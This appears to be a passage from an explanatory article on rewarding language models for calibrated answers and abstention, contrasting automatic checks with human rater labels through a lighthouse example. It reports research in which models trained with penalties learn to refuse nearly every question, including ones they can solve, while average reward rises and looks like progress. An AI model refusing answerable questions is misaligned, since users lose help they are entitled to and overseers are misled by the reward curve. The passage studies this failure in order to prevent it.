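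*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proved that heavier penalties can drive a model to refuse everything. If answering every question would lose points on average, training lowers the model's tendency to answer all questions, including those it could get right. The strength of each correction is proportional to a(1 − a), where a is the chance of answering, so it falls from 0.25 at a = 0.5 to about 0.01 at a = 0.01. The penalty for drifting from the starting model shrinks by the same factor, so nothing pulls the model back. Meanwhile, its average reward rises towards zero, which looks like progress on a chart. In an experiment, a small language model stopped answering questions within ten training steps, even though it could still solve them.

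Che and colleagues recommend making the model answer every question during training and state its confidence, c. The model receives one reward for being correct and another equal to 1 − (Y − c)², where Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a false one. The second reward is highest on average when c equals the true chance of being right. The developer applies the threshold only when people use the model. If the model answered "1811" with a confidence of 0.6 and the threshold was 0.75, the user would see "I don't know". The same model could then be used for a pub quiz and in a hospital, with a different threshold for each.

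Other work has found similar failures. *KARL* (2026) describes an "abstention trap", in which models learn to abstain early in training, before they have had a chance to find correct answers. In *Abstain-R1* (2026), models trained without a penalty for abstaining on answerable questions refused far more of them, and their accuracy on those questions dropped sharply. A penalty of 1 point worked better than one of half a point. Automatic rewards therefore need the same protection against needless caution as rater training does.

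### Where human labels are still needed

For a question like the one about the Bell Rock, a developer can now use a reliable record of the date and a rule for scoring each reply, instead of asking raters to choose between "1822" and "I don't know". Automatic rewards can also handle some questions that have no answer. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports better abstention on tasks that leave out necessary information, and reasoning that was 44 per cent shorter on average. Someone still has to identify which tasks are incomplete before such a reward can work.

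Human labels matter most where software has no answer to compare with. Lamparth and colleagues call RLHF the main way to shape behaviour that nobody can verify automatically. For questions about the lighthouse, the work might divide as follows:

| Request | Main source of the reward | What raters contribute |
|---|---|---|
| "When did keepers first light the lamp?" | Automatic check against a record | Building the answer key and correcting errors in it |
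| "How tall is the lighthouse?", without saying which one | Automatic check, if the key marks the question as incomplete | Deciding which questions are too vague to answer |
| "Write 500 words on how the builders worked." | AI checks of separate claims, plus human labels | Judging claims that no record settles, and whether the whole account has support |
| "Was the engineer treated fairly?" | Human labels | Judging whether the answer's confidence fits disputed evidence |
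| Any question that the model cannot answer | Automatic check for the abstention, human labels for its wording | Judging whether the reply gives the user a useful next step |

Rater training would help most in the last three rows, which are also the hardest to teach and test. A keyed pair about a date has a clear answer, but experts may disagree about how much doubt a 500-word history should express. The practice pairs should therefore include long answers with one or two invented details among many true ones.

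Automatic rewards might eventually reduce the need for these labels too, if a model that learns to admit it doesn't know a date also stops inventing details in longer answers. *TruthRL* does not settle this, because its tests used factual questions with known answers. A developer could test this by tuning a model only on short questions with automatic rewards, then asking trained raters to check the claims in its long answers.
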